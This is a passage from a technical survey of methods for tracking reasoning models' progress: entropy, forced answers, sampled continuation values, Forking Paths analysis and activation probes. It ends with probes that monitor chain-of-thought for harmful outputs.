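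In models trained on mathematics or distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scaffold words drove the entropy at 26% to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. The share was 0% to 3% in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families. One can't simply discard the connectives, however, because they carry information about what follows. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, the choice of connective carried 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it, so "Wait" and "So" tend to be followed by different content. Papamichalis and Ruane tested no model with more than 3 billion weights, and the results depend on which words count as scaffold.

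Entropy averaged over a trace is hard to interpret. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) sorted tokens by entropy and found that the lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total. The high-entropy tokens were mainly transition words, so the average roughly measures how often these words occur. In *ERR+* (2026), however, the running average of entropy fell more sharply in traces that ended in the right answer than in traces that ended in a wrong one. These findings are compatible, because a trace that is going well may contain fewer and fewer words like "wait". *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews the conflicting results and finds no consensus on what entropy in a trace captures. One study it covers found the entropies within the trace uninformative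 and preferred the entropy at the first token of the answer.

### Forcing an answer

Forced answering is a more direct way to find out which answer the model has reached. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which goes back to work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023. The researcher generates a full trace and cuts it into steps. After each step i, they take the text so far, append the end-of-reasoning marker and the beginning of an answer, and have the model complete the answer. Repeating this at every step gives the answers A_0, A_1, …, A_n, where A_0 is the answer without any reasoning.

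The exact wording varies. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* appends "The final answer is" and the opening of the box in which models usually put mathematical answers. The model then generates at most 64 tokens, always picking the most likely one. This gives only one answer per prefix, so it can't show whether a second answer was almost as likely. Estimating f_t requires repeated sampling or the probabilities of the answer tokens.

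A model rarely stops reasoning halfway through a calculation. Forced answering therefore puts it in an unusual situation, and the answer may reflect the interruption more than the model's state before it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) provide some evidence for this objection in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They cut off 160 traces, and 69% yielded no answer without the forcing text, so those prefixes have no natural answer to compare with the forced one.

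Accuracy also depends on how the model is asked for its answer. *VERS* (2026) asked for a boxed answer at every paragraph break until four in a row agreed. On 387 questions, that answer was correct 39.5% of the time. When the model instead ended its reasoning at the same point and wrote an answer in its own way, it was correct 49.4% of the time, and when it continued reasoning, it was correct about 53% of the time. The two ways of stopping used identical prefixes, so the gap of almost ten points between them comes from the procedure. One likely reason is that a model with room to write an answer can still do some of the reasoning as it writes.

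Forced answers also depend heavily on the most recent text. Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence at 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the right answer. The sentence claimed that there was an error and gave a wrong answer. Forced answers right after the insertion were correct in 32.2% of cases and repeated the inserted answer in 64.4%. When the model continued reasoning instead, 93.6% of its continuations ended in the right answer, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. A researcher who had only the forced answers would wrongly conclude that the insertion had often changed the answer the model would reach.

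Forced answering still measures what the model answers under a stated procedure, which is the right thing to measure if an operator actually cuts reasoning short to save money. The wording also seems to matter less when the model only has to state an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that 31% of cut-off traces gave an answer without the forcing text. In those traces, the natural and forced answers agreed on correctness 85.7% of the time, though this amounts to only about 50 traces. Sampling the forced answer instead of taking the most likely tokens changed accuracy by 0.7 points.

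One can also check whether a forced answer is based on the prefix. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) searches the answer for signs that the model kept reasoning after the stop, such as thinking markers. A judge model then rates whether the reasoning in the prefix justifies the answer, because a model can answer correctly even when the prefix doesn't contain enough information to support the answer. Comparing forced answers with sampled continuations is a stronger check, because a continuation extends the model's own text without inserting anything foreign. When the two disagree, as they did after the inserted error, the forced answer is a poor predictor of where the reasoning is heading.

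### Continuation value and its estimate

Write V(s_t) for the continuation value, the probability of ending in the correct answer. It depends on the model, the sampling settings and any limit on length. The direct estimate is to sample n rollouts and count the number k that end correctly:

V̂(s_t) = k / n, with standard error √(V(1 − V) / n).

Suppose ten continuations of a trace on the train problem split 5 to 5 between 16:25 and 16:45. The estimated value is 0.5 and the outcome entropy is 1 bit. The model then writes one more step, "so the journey takes 1 hour 35 minutes", and ten new continuations split 9 to 1 in favour of 16:25. The estimated value is now 0.9 and the entropy is 0.47 bits.

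With so few samples, even this rise of 0.4 is only moderately secure. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 0.18, so the rise is a little over two standard errors. With 8 rollouts at a true rate of 0.5, a single estimate has a standard error of √(0.25/8) = 0.18, and anything from 3 to 5 correct answers would be unsurprising. Eight rollouts are too few to detect a change of 0.05 between neighbouring steps. Detecting it at two standard errors near a value of 0.5 requires about 800 rollouts from each prefix.

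Small samples also make the outcome distribution look more certain than it is. If two outcomes are equally likely, the true entropy is 1 bit. Two sampled continuations will agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, giving an estimate of 1 bit, so the average estimate is only 0.5 bits.

*BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors this noise causes. The researchers built branching trees of partial solutions to mathematics problems and sampled 256 continuations from each branching point to estimate a reference value. Where the reference value changed by at least 0.05 from one point to the next, averages over the few continuations in the tree got the direction wrong 24.8% of the time. A method that pools evidence across the tree reduced this to 8.9%. Even 256 continuations leave a standard error of about 0.03 near a value of 0.5, so the reference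 itself must have been wrong about some of the smallest changes.

The fall in entropy from 1 to 0.47 bits would have been the same if nine of the ten continuations had ended at 16:45. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) tested how often falling answer entropy accompanies progress towards the right answer. At points along each trace, the researchers used rollouts to estimate the entropy of the answer and the surprise of the correct answer, −log p(correct), and correlated the two. A positive correlation means that the right answer becomes more probable as uncertainty falls.

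Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four sets of problems. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the correlation for Gemma-2-9B was −0.30 before instruction tuning and 0.64 after it, and several other models changed in the same way. On the harder competition problems in MATH, the correlation was negative for nine models. The researchers attribute this to the problems being too hard for the models. That explanation is less convincing for the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which had the most negative correlation on MATH (−0.77) even though it was trained for mathematical reasoning. Falling entropy is therefore a usable sign of progress only when someone has checked it for the model and task in question.

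### Why the expected change is zero

Continuation value has a property that forced answers lack. Along traces sampled from the model itself, the expected next value equals the present value.

The proof takes two lines. To finish correctly from s_t, the model must first write some token v and then finish correctly from the longer prefix s_t v. Adding up over all possible tokens gives

V(s_t) = Σ_v p(v | s_t) V(s_t v).

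The right-hand side is the average of the next value, weighted by the probability of each token, so it equals E[V(s_(t+1)) | s_t]. A process with this property is a martingale, and *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which the amount a player can expect to hold after the next round equals what the player has now. The same argument works for whole steps and for the probability of any particular answer.

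In the train example, V is 0.8 after "95 minutes is 1 hour and". Suppose it rises to 1 if the model writes "35" or any of the rarer tokens, and falls to 0.2 if the model writes "55", which has probability 0.25. The average is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, the same as before. The rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in the earlier example must also be offset by falls after other possible steps. If half of all next steps raise the value to 0.9, the other half must lower it to 0.1 on average.

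The property also limits how much the value can move. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected squared changes over a whole trace add up to V(1 − V), where V is the value at the start. For V = 0.8 this is 0.16. The token after "1 hour and" raises the value by 0.2 with probability 0.75 and lowers it by 0.6 with probability 0.25, so its expected squared change is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.12, three quarters of the total.

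Unlike continuation value, outcome entropy can only fall or stay level on average as the model writes. In the example, it drops from 0.72 bits to an average of 0.18. We should expect outcome entropy to fall for any model, including one that is usually wrong.

If the average continuation value rises or falls steadily over many traces, something other than the reasoning is responsible. One possible cause is selection, since traces leave the average when they finish. Suppose ten traces are running and eight have the right answer. If five of those eight finish, three of the five remaining traces have the right answer. The average over running traces has dropped from 80% to 60%, although no answer has changed.

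Zhou and colleagues found this effect in forced answers on MATH-500. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on the traces that kept running rose by 8.5 points, but removing the finished traces from the average lowered it by 16.8 points.

Changed sampling settings can also cause drift. If a researcher always takes the most likely token, the train trace always continues with "35" and its value always rises from 0.8 to 1. Giving every rollout a fresh length limit, instead of what remains of the original one, also causes drift. So may a probe that estimates V, if its estimates are systematically too low early in a trace. Ordinary rollout noise produces jumps in both directions but no steady drift.

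Forced-answer accuracy can drift over a trace because further reasoning can improve the answer the model would give now. At the end of the trace, it must equal the continuation value, V. If it is 0.3 while V is 0.8, it has to rise by 0.5 on average before the end. V alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether to stop. Two prefixes may both have V = 0.5 while their forced answers are right 75% and 25% of the time, so stopping raises accuracy on average in the first case and lowers it in the second.

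### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used sampled continuations to find the individual tokens that decide an answer. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, works as follows:

1. The model writes one response, the base path, by taking the likeliest token each time.
2. At every position t, a program lists up to ten tokens w that have a probability of at least 5%.
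3. For each of these tokens, the model writes 30 continuations from the base path up to t followed by w.
4. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation, which gives an outcome distribution o_(t,w) for each token.
5. The program combines these distributions, weighted by the probability of each token: o_t = Σ_w p(w | prefix) o_(t,w).
6. A statistical model searches the series o_0, o_1, o_2, … for abrupt changes.

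Finally, the researchers reduce each o_t to its distance from o_0. The statistical model divides the resulting curve into segments, each with its own level and slope, and compares this segmented curve with one that has no breaks. They accept a change when the data favour at least one break by more than 9 to 1. The base path isn't a random sample from the model, so o_t may drift along it for the reason given above.

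They applied the method to GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of names. It was 27% on GSM8K and 43% on MMLU. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth and a film. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" in its first reasoning step. After that, nearly all continuations gave Mia Sara as the answer. Other changes occurred at seemingly unimportant tokens, such as an opening parenthesis.

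The analysis took about a million tokens, or $2, per response. GPT-3.5 is an old model that wrote short chains of thought, so these rates may not carry over to current reasoning models. The method also needs a rule for which outcomes count as the same. This rule is simple for multiple-choice questions, but free-form answers have to be grouped by meaning.

### What Forking Fast saves

With 30 continuations per token, many apparent changes in o_t could be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model at every sentence. They sampled 200 continuations for each alternative and generated 1.77 billion tokens in total.

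With hundreds of continuations, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations. Sampling error shrinks at this rate, so most of the jitter in small samples is noise and not evidence about the model.

Forking Fast uses this pattern to estimate the distribution of answers from fewer samples. A program first looks for points where the counts of answers change too much to come from one stable distribution, with a penalty for each break it adds. Between breaks, it pools the counts from neighbouring positions and gives nearer ones more weight. It never pools across a break, so it doesn't smooth out a real fork. To choose the penalty and the amount of pooling, it holds out a fifth of the continuations and tests which settings predict them best. A jump that appears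 only in the other four fifths doesn't improve that prediction, so the program tends to treat it as noise.

When the researchers resampled every fourth token, smoothing made 5 continuations about as informative as 25, and 30 about as informative as 100. Smoothing no longer helped at 100 continuations. Wider spacing saves more computation but can miss forks. With 30 continuations, the error near forks more than doubled when the spacing grew from 4 to 16 tokens.

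Smoothing was slightly worse than the raw data at the largest forks, which are often of most interest. The method's 90% intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time on the development questions, so the researchers recommend using its estimates without the intervals. An AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and fairly short continuations. Even the version that uses less compute requires many extra runs for each trace, which is why Bigelow and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that activations might predict forks without any sampling.

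## What can probes read from activations?

A probe uses activations that the model has already computed, so each estimate takes almost no compute compared with sampling continuations. However, researchers must first collect and label traces to train it. The labels determine what the probe's score means, so two probes for "correctness" may predict different things if they were trained on different labels.

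### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know, each time a model arrives at an answer to a problem like the train problem, whether that answer is right. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the target. Whether the latest answer is right and whether the final answer will be right are separate targets. After "which gives an arrival time of 16:45", the latest answer is wrong, but the final answer will be right if the model corrects itself.
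2. Choose a layer and a token position. Many researchers take the last token of a step, because attention gives that position access to the whole step and everything before it. Others average over all the step's tokens.
3. Run the model on many problems and save the activations at the chosen places.
4. Label each saved activation, using an automatic check of the answer, a judge model, rollouts or human readers.
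5. Divide the problems into training, validation and test sets.
6. Adjust the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where p is the probe's output and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
7. Calibrate the scores on the validation problems, then measure performance on the test problems.

The training and test data have to be divided by problem, not by trace or step. Suppose the model solves a problem in nine of ten traces, and eight of the ten go into the training set. A probe that only recognises the problem can predict "right" for the other two traces and will usually be correct, even though it can't check an answer. Dividing by step is worse, because steps from the same trace have even more in common.

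Researchers often calibrate a probe by fitting two numbers, a and c, so that σ(az + c) matches the observed frequencies, where z is the probe's raw output and σ is the logistic function. They commonly measure the remaining miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort the predictions into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of positive cases in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin has 60 predictions that average 0.9, of which 80% are positive, and another has 40 that average 0.4, of which 45% are positive. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

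### Linear, nonlinear and attention probes

For an activation vector h, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. If h has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 numbers to learn. It only adds up separate contributions, so it can't detect a property such as "exactly one of these two features is present".

A small neural network, or MLP, can detect such combinations because it has a layer of intermediate units:

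p = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 128 intermediate units, this probe has 524,545 numbers to learn.

Both designs take a single vector, so a researcher who wants to use a whole step must pick one token or average over several. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token:

α_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j),  p = σ(w · Σ_i α_i h_i + b).

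The learned vector q determines how much weight an attention probe gives each token. If only one token in a 20-token step contains the evidence, plain averaging gives that token a twentieth of the weight, while an attention probe can give it nearly all the weight.

A more flexible probe isn't always better, because it may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) used only linear probes for this reason. The gain from flexibility can also be small. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the designs identified important steps in mathematical reasoning. On the larger of its two problem sets, an MLP was 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe with the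 same input. Small transformers that processed every token separately did worse than probes on averaged activations, and took much more computation to train.

### Whether an answer or a step is correct

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied the intermediate answers that a model reaches before checking them or trying another approach. They split each trace into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at each paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each chunk and judged whether it was correct. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe's input was the last layer's activation at the chunk's final token. They trained each probe on at most 1,000 problems and tested it on separate ones.

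For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion weights, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on the AIME competition problems and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. Many of the selected probes were linear. The AUROC for a 32-billion-weight model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test contained only 25 problems. The ECE was below 0.1 for most combinations of model and dataset, but some values on AIME reached 0.13 or 0.14, even though the paper describes the ECE as below 0.1.

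The probes could also predict whether the model's next answer would be right before the model wrote it. On MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at its peak. But about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have nearly matched the peak. The training loss gave less weight to right answers, which were more common, and this can lower accuracy. AUROC is therefore the fairer measure, and it also rose towards the end of the chunk.

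Correctness was harder to read in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model that wasn't trained on long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. The comparison is slightly uneven, because each short solution gave the probe one example, while each long trace gave about six.

They then used the probe to stop the 8-billion-weight model early on MATH. Stopping at the first answer with a score above 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens and left accuracy at 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes correctness but fails to use this information efficiently. The savings show that the score is useful, but not that the model had already computed an estimate of correctness, because the probe may combine cues that the model never combines. The main experiments also include no classifier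 trained on the text, so they can't show what the activations add beyond the text.

*Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compares its probe, UHead, with models that read text, on the task of predicting whether each reasoning step is correct. The usual tool for this task is a process reward model, a separate language model trained to score reasoning steps. The process reward models tested had between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, while UHead had 9.8 million.

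For each token, UHead takes as input the attention weights on the previous one to three tokens and the model's scores for the most likely next tokens, rather than hidden-state vectors. Small transformer layers process these features, and the probe then averages the results over the step and classifies the average. It was trained on about 32,000 of Qwen3-8B's solutions to math problems, with steps labelled by either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself.

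The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that are flagged. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of wrong steps in the data, so the columns below have different baselines.

| Score for finding wrong steps | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All eight datasets |
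|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Probability of the step's text | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Best reward model (7 billion weights) | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| UHead, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| UHead, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |

UHead performed worse than the best reward model in mathematics and slightly better elsewhere, although it was trained only on mathematics. It also had an advantage unrelated to its access to the model's internals, because it was trained on output from the same model it was judging. DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the test labels. Its labels matched human labels on 87% to 99% of steps, depending on the dataset.

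The UHead probe and the reward models seem to detect partly different errors. On MATH, one reward model scored 0.586 and UHead 0.529, while a simple combination of the two reached 0.613. UHead detects wrong steps better than a probability score that needs no training, but it didn't lead to noticeably better answers when Ni and colleagues used the scores to choose among five or ten complete solutions. The solutions chosen using UHead were right 62.8% of the time on average, compared with 62.7% for the probability score and 61.5% for the best reward models.

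### How far through the trace the model is

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues asked whether activations reveal how much of a trace is left. They generated traces for about 25,000 mathematics questions and divided each into ten equal parts. A linear probe received the activation at one token and predicted which tenth the token came from. Since there are ten classes, the probe computes a score z_q for each part q and converts the scores into probabilities:

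z_q = w_q · h + b_q,  p_q = exp(z_q) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The best probe, trained on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, predicted the right tenth 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and was off by 1.09 tenths on average. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues had kept out of training, accuracy fell to 21.2% and the average error rose to 2.02 tenths.

For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a smaller mathematics model, the best probe's accuracy fell from 30.7% to 13.1% on the long traces. Its average error rose to 2.95 tenths, which is worse than the 2.5 tenths that always guessing the fifth tenth would give.

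One would expect this if the probe mainly estimates the token's position and relies on the usual length of a trace. Token 4,000 is 80% of the way through a trace of 5,000 tokens but 20% of the way through one of 20,000. The researchers warn that their labels can reflect token position and expected length as well as progress in solving the problem.

The target also limits how accurate any probe can be, because two continuations of the same prefix may have very different lengths. The prefix then has no single correct progress value, so the researchers define progress after k tokens as k / (k + E[L]), where E[L] is the average length of the remaining text. However, each training label uses the length of only one continuation. If a model has written 1,000 tokens and is equally likely to need 1,000 or 3,000 more, the label will be either 50% or 25%, although the activation is the same in both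 cases.

They also trained models to write progress estimates into their own traces. On mathematics problems, the best version of Qwen3-4B was off by 16 percentage points on average, a smaller error than that of baselines that used token position and typical length. The error also generally grew with trace length here.

### Whether a step matters

A step can be correct without contributing anything. Nikankin and colleagues call a step important if the model can no longer reach the right answer without it. In the train problem, the model could probably still reach the right answer without "Let me think about this", but perhaps not without "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes".

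They tested this by giving the model a subset T of the steps and forcing an answer five times. Sufficiency is the share of those answers that are right. A subset consisting only of "The answer is 16:25" would pass this test, so they also required the steps to be plausible as a continuation of the question x:

Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T | x) − PPL(o | x)] / [PPL(a | x) − PPL(o | x)].

PPL is perplexity, which rises with the average surprise per token. Here, o is the full trace and a is the right answer stated without reasoning. Both measures had to be at least 0.8. The researchers also removed any step that gave away the answer by itself and discarded everything after the model had enough to answer.

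To choose which steps to remove first, they used gradients to measure how strongly a small change in an earlier step would affect the probabilities of the words in later steps. They labelled steps with little direct or indirect influence on the end of the trace as removable. They then tried to delete the others one at a time, starting with the least influential, and labelled those that had to stay as important. They left the steps in between unlabelled, which made the classification easier.

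On HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems, the important steps made up 23% to 28% of the shortened traces, depending on the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps from the text, 32% to 41% had to stay. Deleting steps in random order left 24% to 32%, so Gemini's ranking did worse than a random one. The random method had an advantage, though, because it could try to delete every step, while the other two methods first made a selection.

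The probe received the activations from all layers, averaged over a step's tokens. It distinguished important steps from removable ones with 80% to 84% accuracy across five models and two datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model processed the step without the preceding text, accuracy on HARP fell to between 57% and 73%. Gemini's accuracy was at most 60%, even though it was given the whole trace, including later steps that couldn't have affected the activations the probe received.

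The comparison with Gemini favours the probe in two ways. The probe was trained on many labelled examples, while Gemini had only a written definition. That definition was also about whether later sentences would lose their logical basis, whereas the labels record whether the reasoning model could still produce the answer. These can differ because a capable model can often fill in a missing step. ModernBERT, a small text model that the researchers trained on the same labels, is a fairer baseline, and it also did worse than the probe.

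A more serious flaw is that Nikankin and colleagues split their data by step, so steps from the same trace could be in both the training and the evaluation set. The share of removable steps varied widely between problems, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising which problem a step came from. This is easier with activations that include the full context than with a single sentence. The researchers also reported the best evaluation accuracy over 30 rounds of training. For both reasons, accuracy on new problems may be lower than 80%.

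The labels depend partly on gradients inside the model, which a probe on the same model might pick up. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 83% with labels from the random deletions instead, which rules out this kind of circularity.

When one model read another model's trace, a probe on the reading model's activations also predicted the importance labels about as well as a probe on the model that wrote the trace. The reading model had only the text, so the text must contain the information too, though in a less usable form. This qualifies the paper's statement that activations contain more information than tokens.

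### Which other answers are still possible

Forking Paths Analysis estimates the outcome distribution by sampling continuations at every token. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether a linear probe could predict this distribution from one activation. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ten multiple-choice algebra questions and measured the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

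KL(o_t ‖ ô_t) = Σ_a o_t(a) ln[o_t(a) / ô_t(a)],

where o_t(a) is the sampled probability of answer a and ô_t(a) is the probe's prediction. It is zero if the two distributions match.

The probe's error was 0.11 at layer 8. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85, and predicting equal probabilities gave 1.53. The error was 0.19 for a probe on the activations of another model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, as it read the same text. The researchers take the gap between 0.11 and 0.19 as a sign that Llama's activations may carry information about its future answers beyond what is in the tokens. By itself, the gap could also mean that Gemma, a smaller model, represents the text less well.

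The low error doesn't yet show that such a probe could replace sampling, because the held-out test tokens came from the same responses as the training tokens. Neighbouring tokens often have similar activations and outcome distributions, so a probe can do well by interpolating between training tokens. Using it on new problems would first require evidence that it works on problems outside its training data.

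Zur and colleagues also tried to change the answer by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. To make the vector for an answer A, they took the average activation in 500 responses that ended in A and subtracted the average in 500 that ended in another answer. They added the vector from a given token onwards and sampled ten continuations. They measured success as the share of continuations that ended in A, minus the share expected without steering.

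In one question, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. Steering towards it worked fairly well until the model wrote that it would "calculate the loss". At the word "loss", the outcome distribution moved sharply to a 3% loss, and steering almost stopped working.

For this question, the correlation between steering success and the unsteered probability of the right answer was 0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale. The researchers conclude that steering works best while the model is still undecided. The example fits this conclusion, but the correlation shows only that it is easier to steer the model towards an answer it already had some chance of giving. The steering experiments covered only four questions.

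### What a model's own question reveals

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, interrupted a model's reasoning and told it to ask a teacher a question about one of its steps. The teacher was usually another copy of the same model. Before the teacher replied, a small MLP predicted how often the model would reach the right answer, using the last layer's activations from before and after the question.

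They evaluated the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)².

Here p_i is the forecast and y_i is the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower values are better. Forecasts of 0.8 for a run that ends right and 0.6 for one that ends wrong give (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.20.

The Brier score has to be compared with that of a constant forecast. If a fraction r of runs end in a correct answer, always forecasting r scores r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when half the runs are correct and 0.09 when 90% are. A score of 0.12 would therefore be good if half the runs were correct, but worse than the constant forecast if 90% were. Zhang and colleagues' probe scored 0.14 on MATH for their 8-billion-parameter model, where a constant forecast would score about 0.18.

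*What Am I Missing?* reports in its main text that the scores improved with model size, from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. But the appendix it cites for the full list gives 0.197 and 0.195 for these models, and 0.209 for the 4-billion-weight model between them, so it is unclear whether size helped. The rank correlations between the predictions and correctness, also in the appendix, are only 0.21 to 0.33, so the probe provides only a little information about the outcome.

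It is also unclear how much the question adds. Luo and colleagues report that activations from before and after the question predicted correctness better when used together than when used separately. But in the detailed comparison, the probe that used both also had more training data and a different training target.

They then used the probe to decide when the model should ask the teacher a question and use the reply to rewrite the step. When they used the probe alone, 29.7% of the selected runs had been heading for a wrong answer. With an external reward model choosing the steps to check, this rose to 51.4%. Accuracy rose by 19.3 percentage points on runs that had consistently been wrong, but fell by 13.8 points on runs that had consistently been right. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so accuracy over all selected runs rose by only 0.22 points.

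### How far probes carry over

A probe for a running model will meet problems unlike the ones it learned from. Zhang and colleagues tested this for correctness by training on one dataset and testing on another. The AUROC values for their 8-billion-weight model were:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
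| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on one of the two easier mathematics sets also worked well on the other. On KnowLogic, the probes trained on mathematics did little better than guessing, but even the probe trained on KnowLogic reached only 0.67, lower than its score on any of the three mathematics sets. The logic questions seem harder for probes in general, so poor transfer explains only part of the low scores.

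Calibration carried over less well than ranking. The probe trained on MATH had an ECE of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on AIME. One reason may be that about 77% of the intermediate answers were right on MATH, but only 35% on AIME. This can't be the whole explanation, because the KnowLogic probe had an ECE of 0.31 on AIME even though KnowLogic's share of right answers was much closer to AIME's. A threshold of 0.9 that is safe on one set of problems may therefore stop a model at many wrong answers on another. An operator would need labelled examples from the new task to find out.

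Among these targets, the evidence is strongest for the correctness of an answer the model has just written, at least in mathematics, because those probes worked on separate problems. A probe for step-level correctness also carried over from mathematics to planning, but it reads attention weights and token scores instead of hidden states. Probes for step importance and the outcome distribution have high accuracy but still need testing on new problems. Progress is the least reliable target because its probes were weakest on long traces, where users would most want to know how much longer to wait.

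## Does the movement of activations over a trace carry extra information?

Most of the probes described so far take one reading at a time, from a single token or an average over a step. A trace produces a series of activations, which researchers can treat as a path through activation space. Two traces on the train problem might reach similar activations at "16:25", one directly and the other after several changes of direction. The shape of the path might predict something that a single reading doesn't.

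The path can move in two ways. Write h_t^l for the hidden state at token t and layer l. Then

Δ_time[t, l] = ‖h_t^l − h_(t−1)^l‖,  Δ_layer[t, l] = ‖h_t^l − h_t^(l−1)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Δ_time compares neighbouring tokens at the same layer. Δ_layer compares neighbouring layers at the same token, so it measures how much one layer changes the vector. Papers on this subject borrow words such as "energy" and "velocity" from physics, but they measure distances, angles and similarities between lists of numbers. None of these is energy or momentum in the physical sense.

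### Running a probe at every token

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) run a probe after every token of the prompt and the chain of thought. The probabilities it gives reduce the path to a single curve, which they call a probe trajectory. Some probes predict whether the model's final response will be harmful, and others predict whether its final answer to a mathematics problem will be wrong. They tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

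A probe that reads only the latest token gives a very jumpy curve. Its output changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The researchers therefore used cumulative max-pooling. The probe converts each token's activation into a vector of learned features, z_i, and keeps the highest value that each feature has reached so far:

z̄_t = max(z_1, …, z_t), separately for each feature.

If three tokens give (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), the pooled features are (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.9). Each pooled feature keeps its highest value so far, so a brief signal is not lost. The pooled features never decrease, but the curve can still fall because some features may count as evidence against harm.

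On the test set of WildGuardMix, a collection of safety data, pooling alone raised the average AUROC for predicting a harmful response from 0.72 with the last token to 0.913 with average pooling and 0.925 with max-pooling. These figures come from one prediction per trace, which does not use the curve's shape.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier on features of the curve's shape, such as its volatility, trend and final level. They compared it with the pooled probe in 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 combinations where the pooled probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier increased AUROC by 0.217 on average. The gain was small where the probe already worked well. For Qwen3-14B on WildGuardMix, for example, AUROC rose from 0.959 to 0.967.

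Some of the largest gains are partly due to probes that ranked cases backwards. The pooled probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307 on Aegis, another safety dataset, so reversing its scores would have given 0.693. The second classifier reached 0.802 without any training on Aegis, an improvement of 0.50 over the original scores but only 0.11 over the reversed ones. However, a user would need labelled examples to know that the scores needed reversing.

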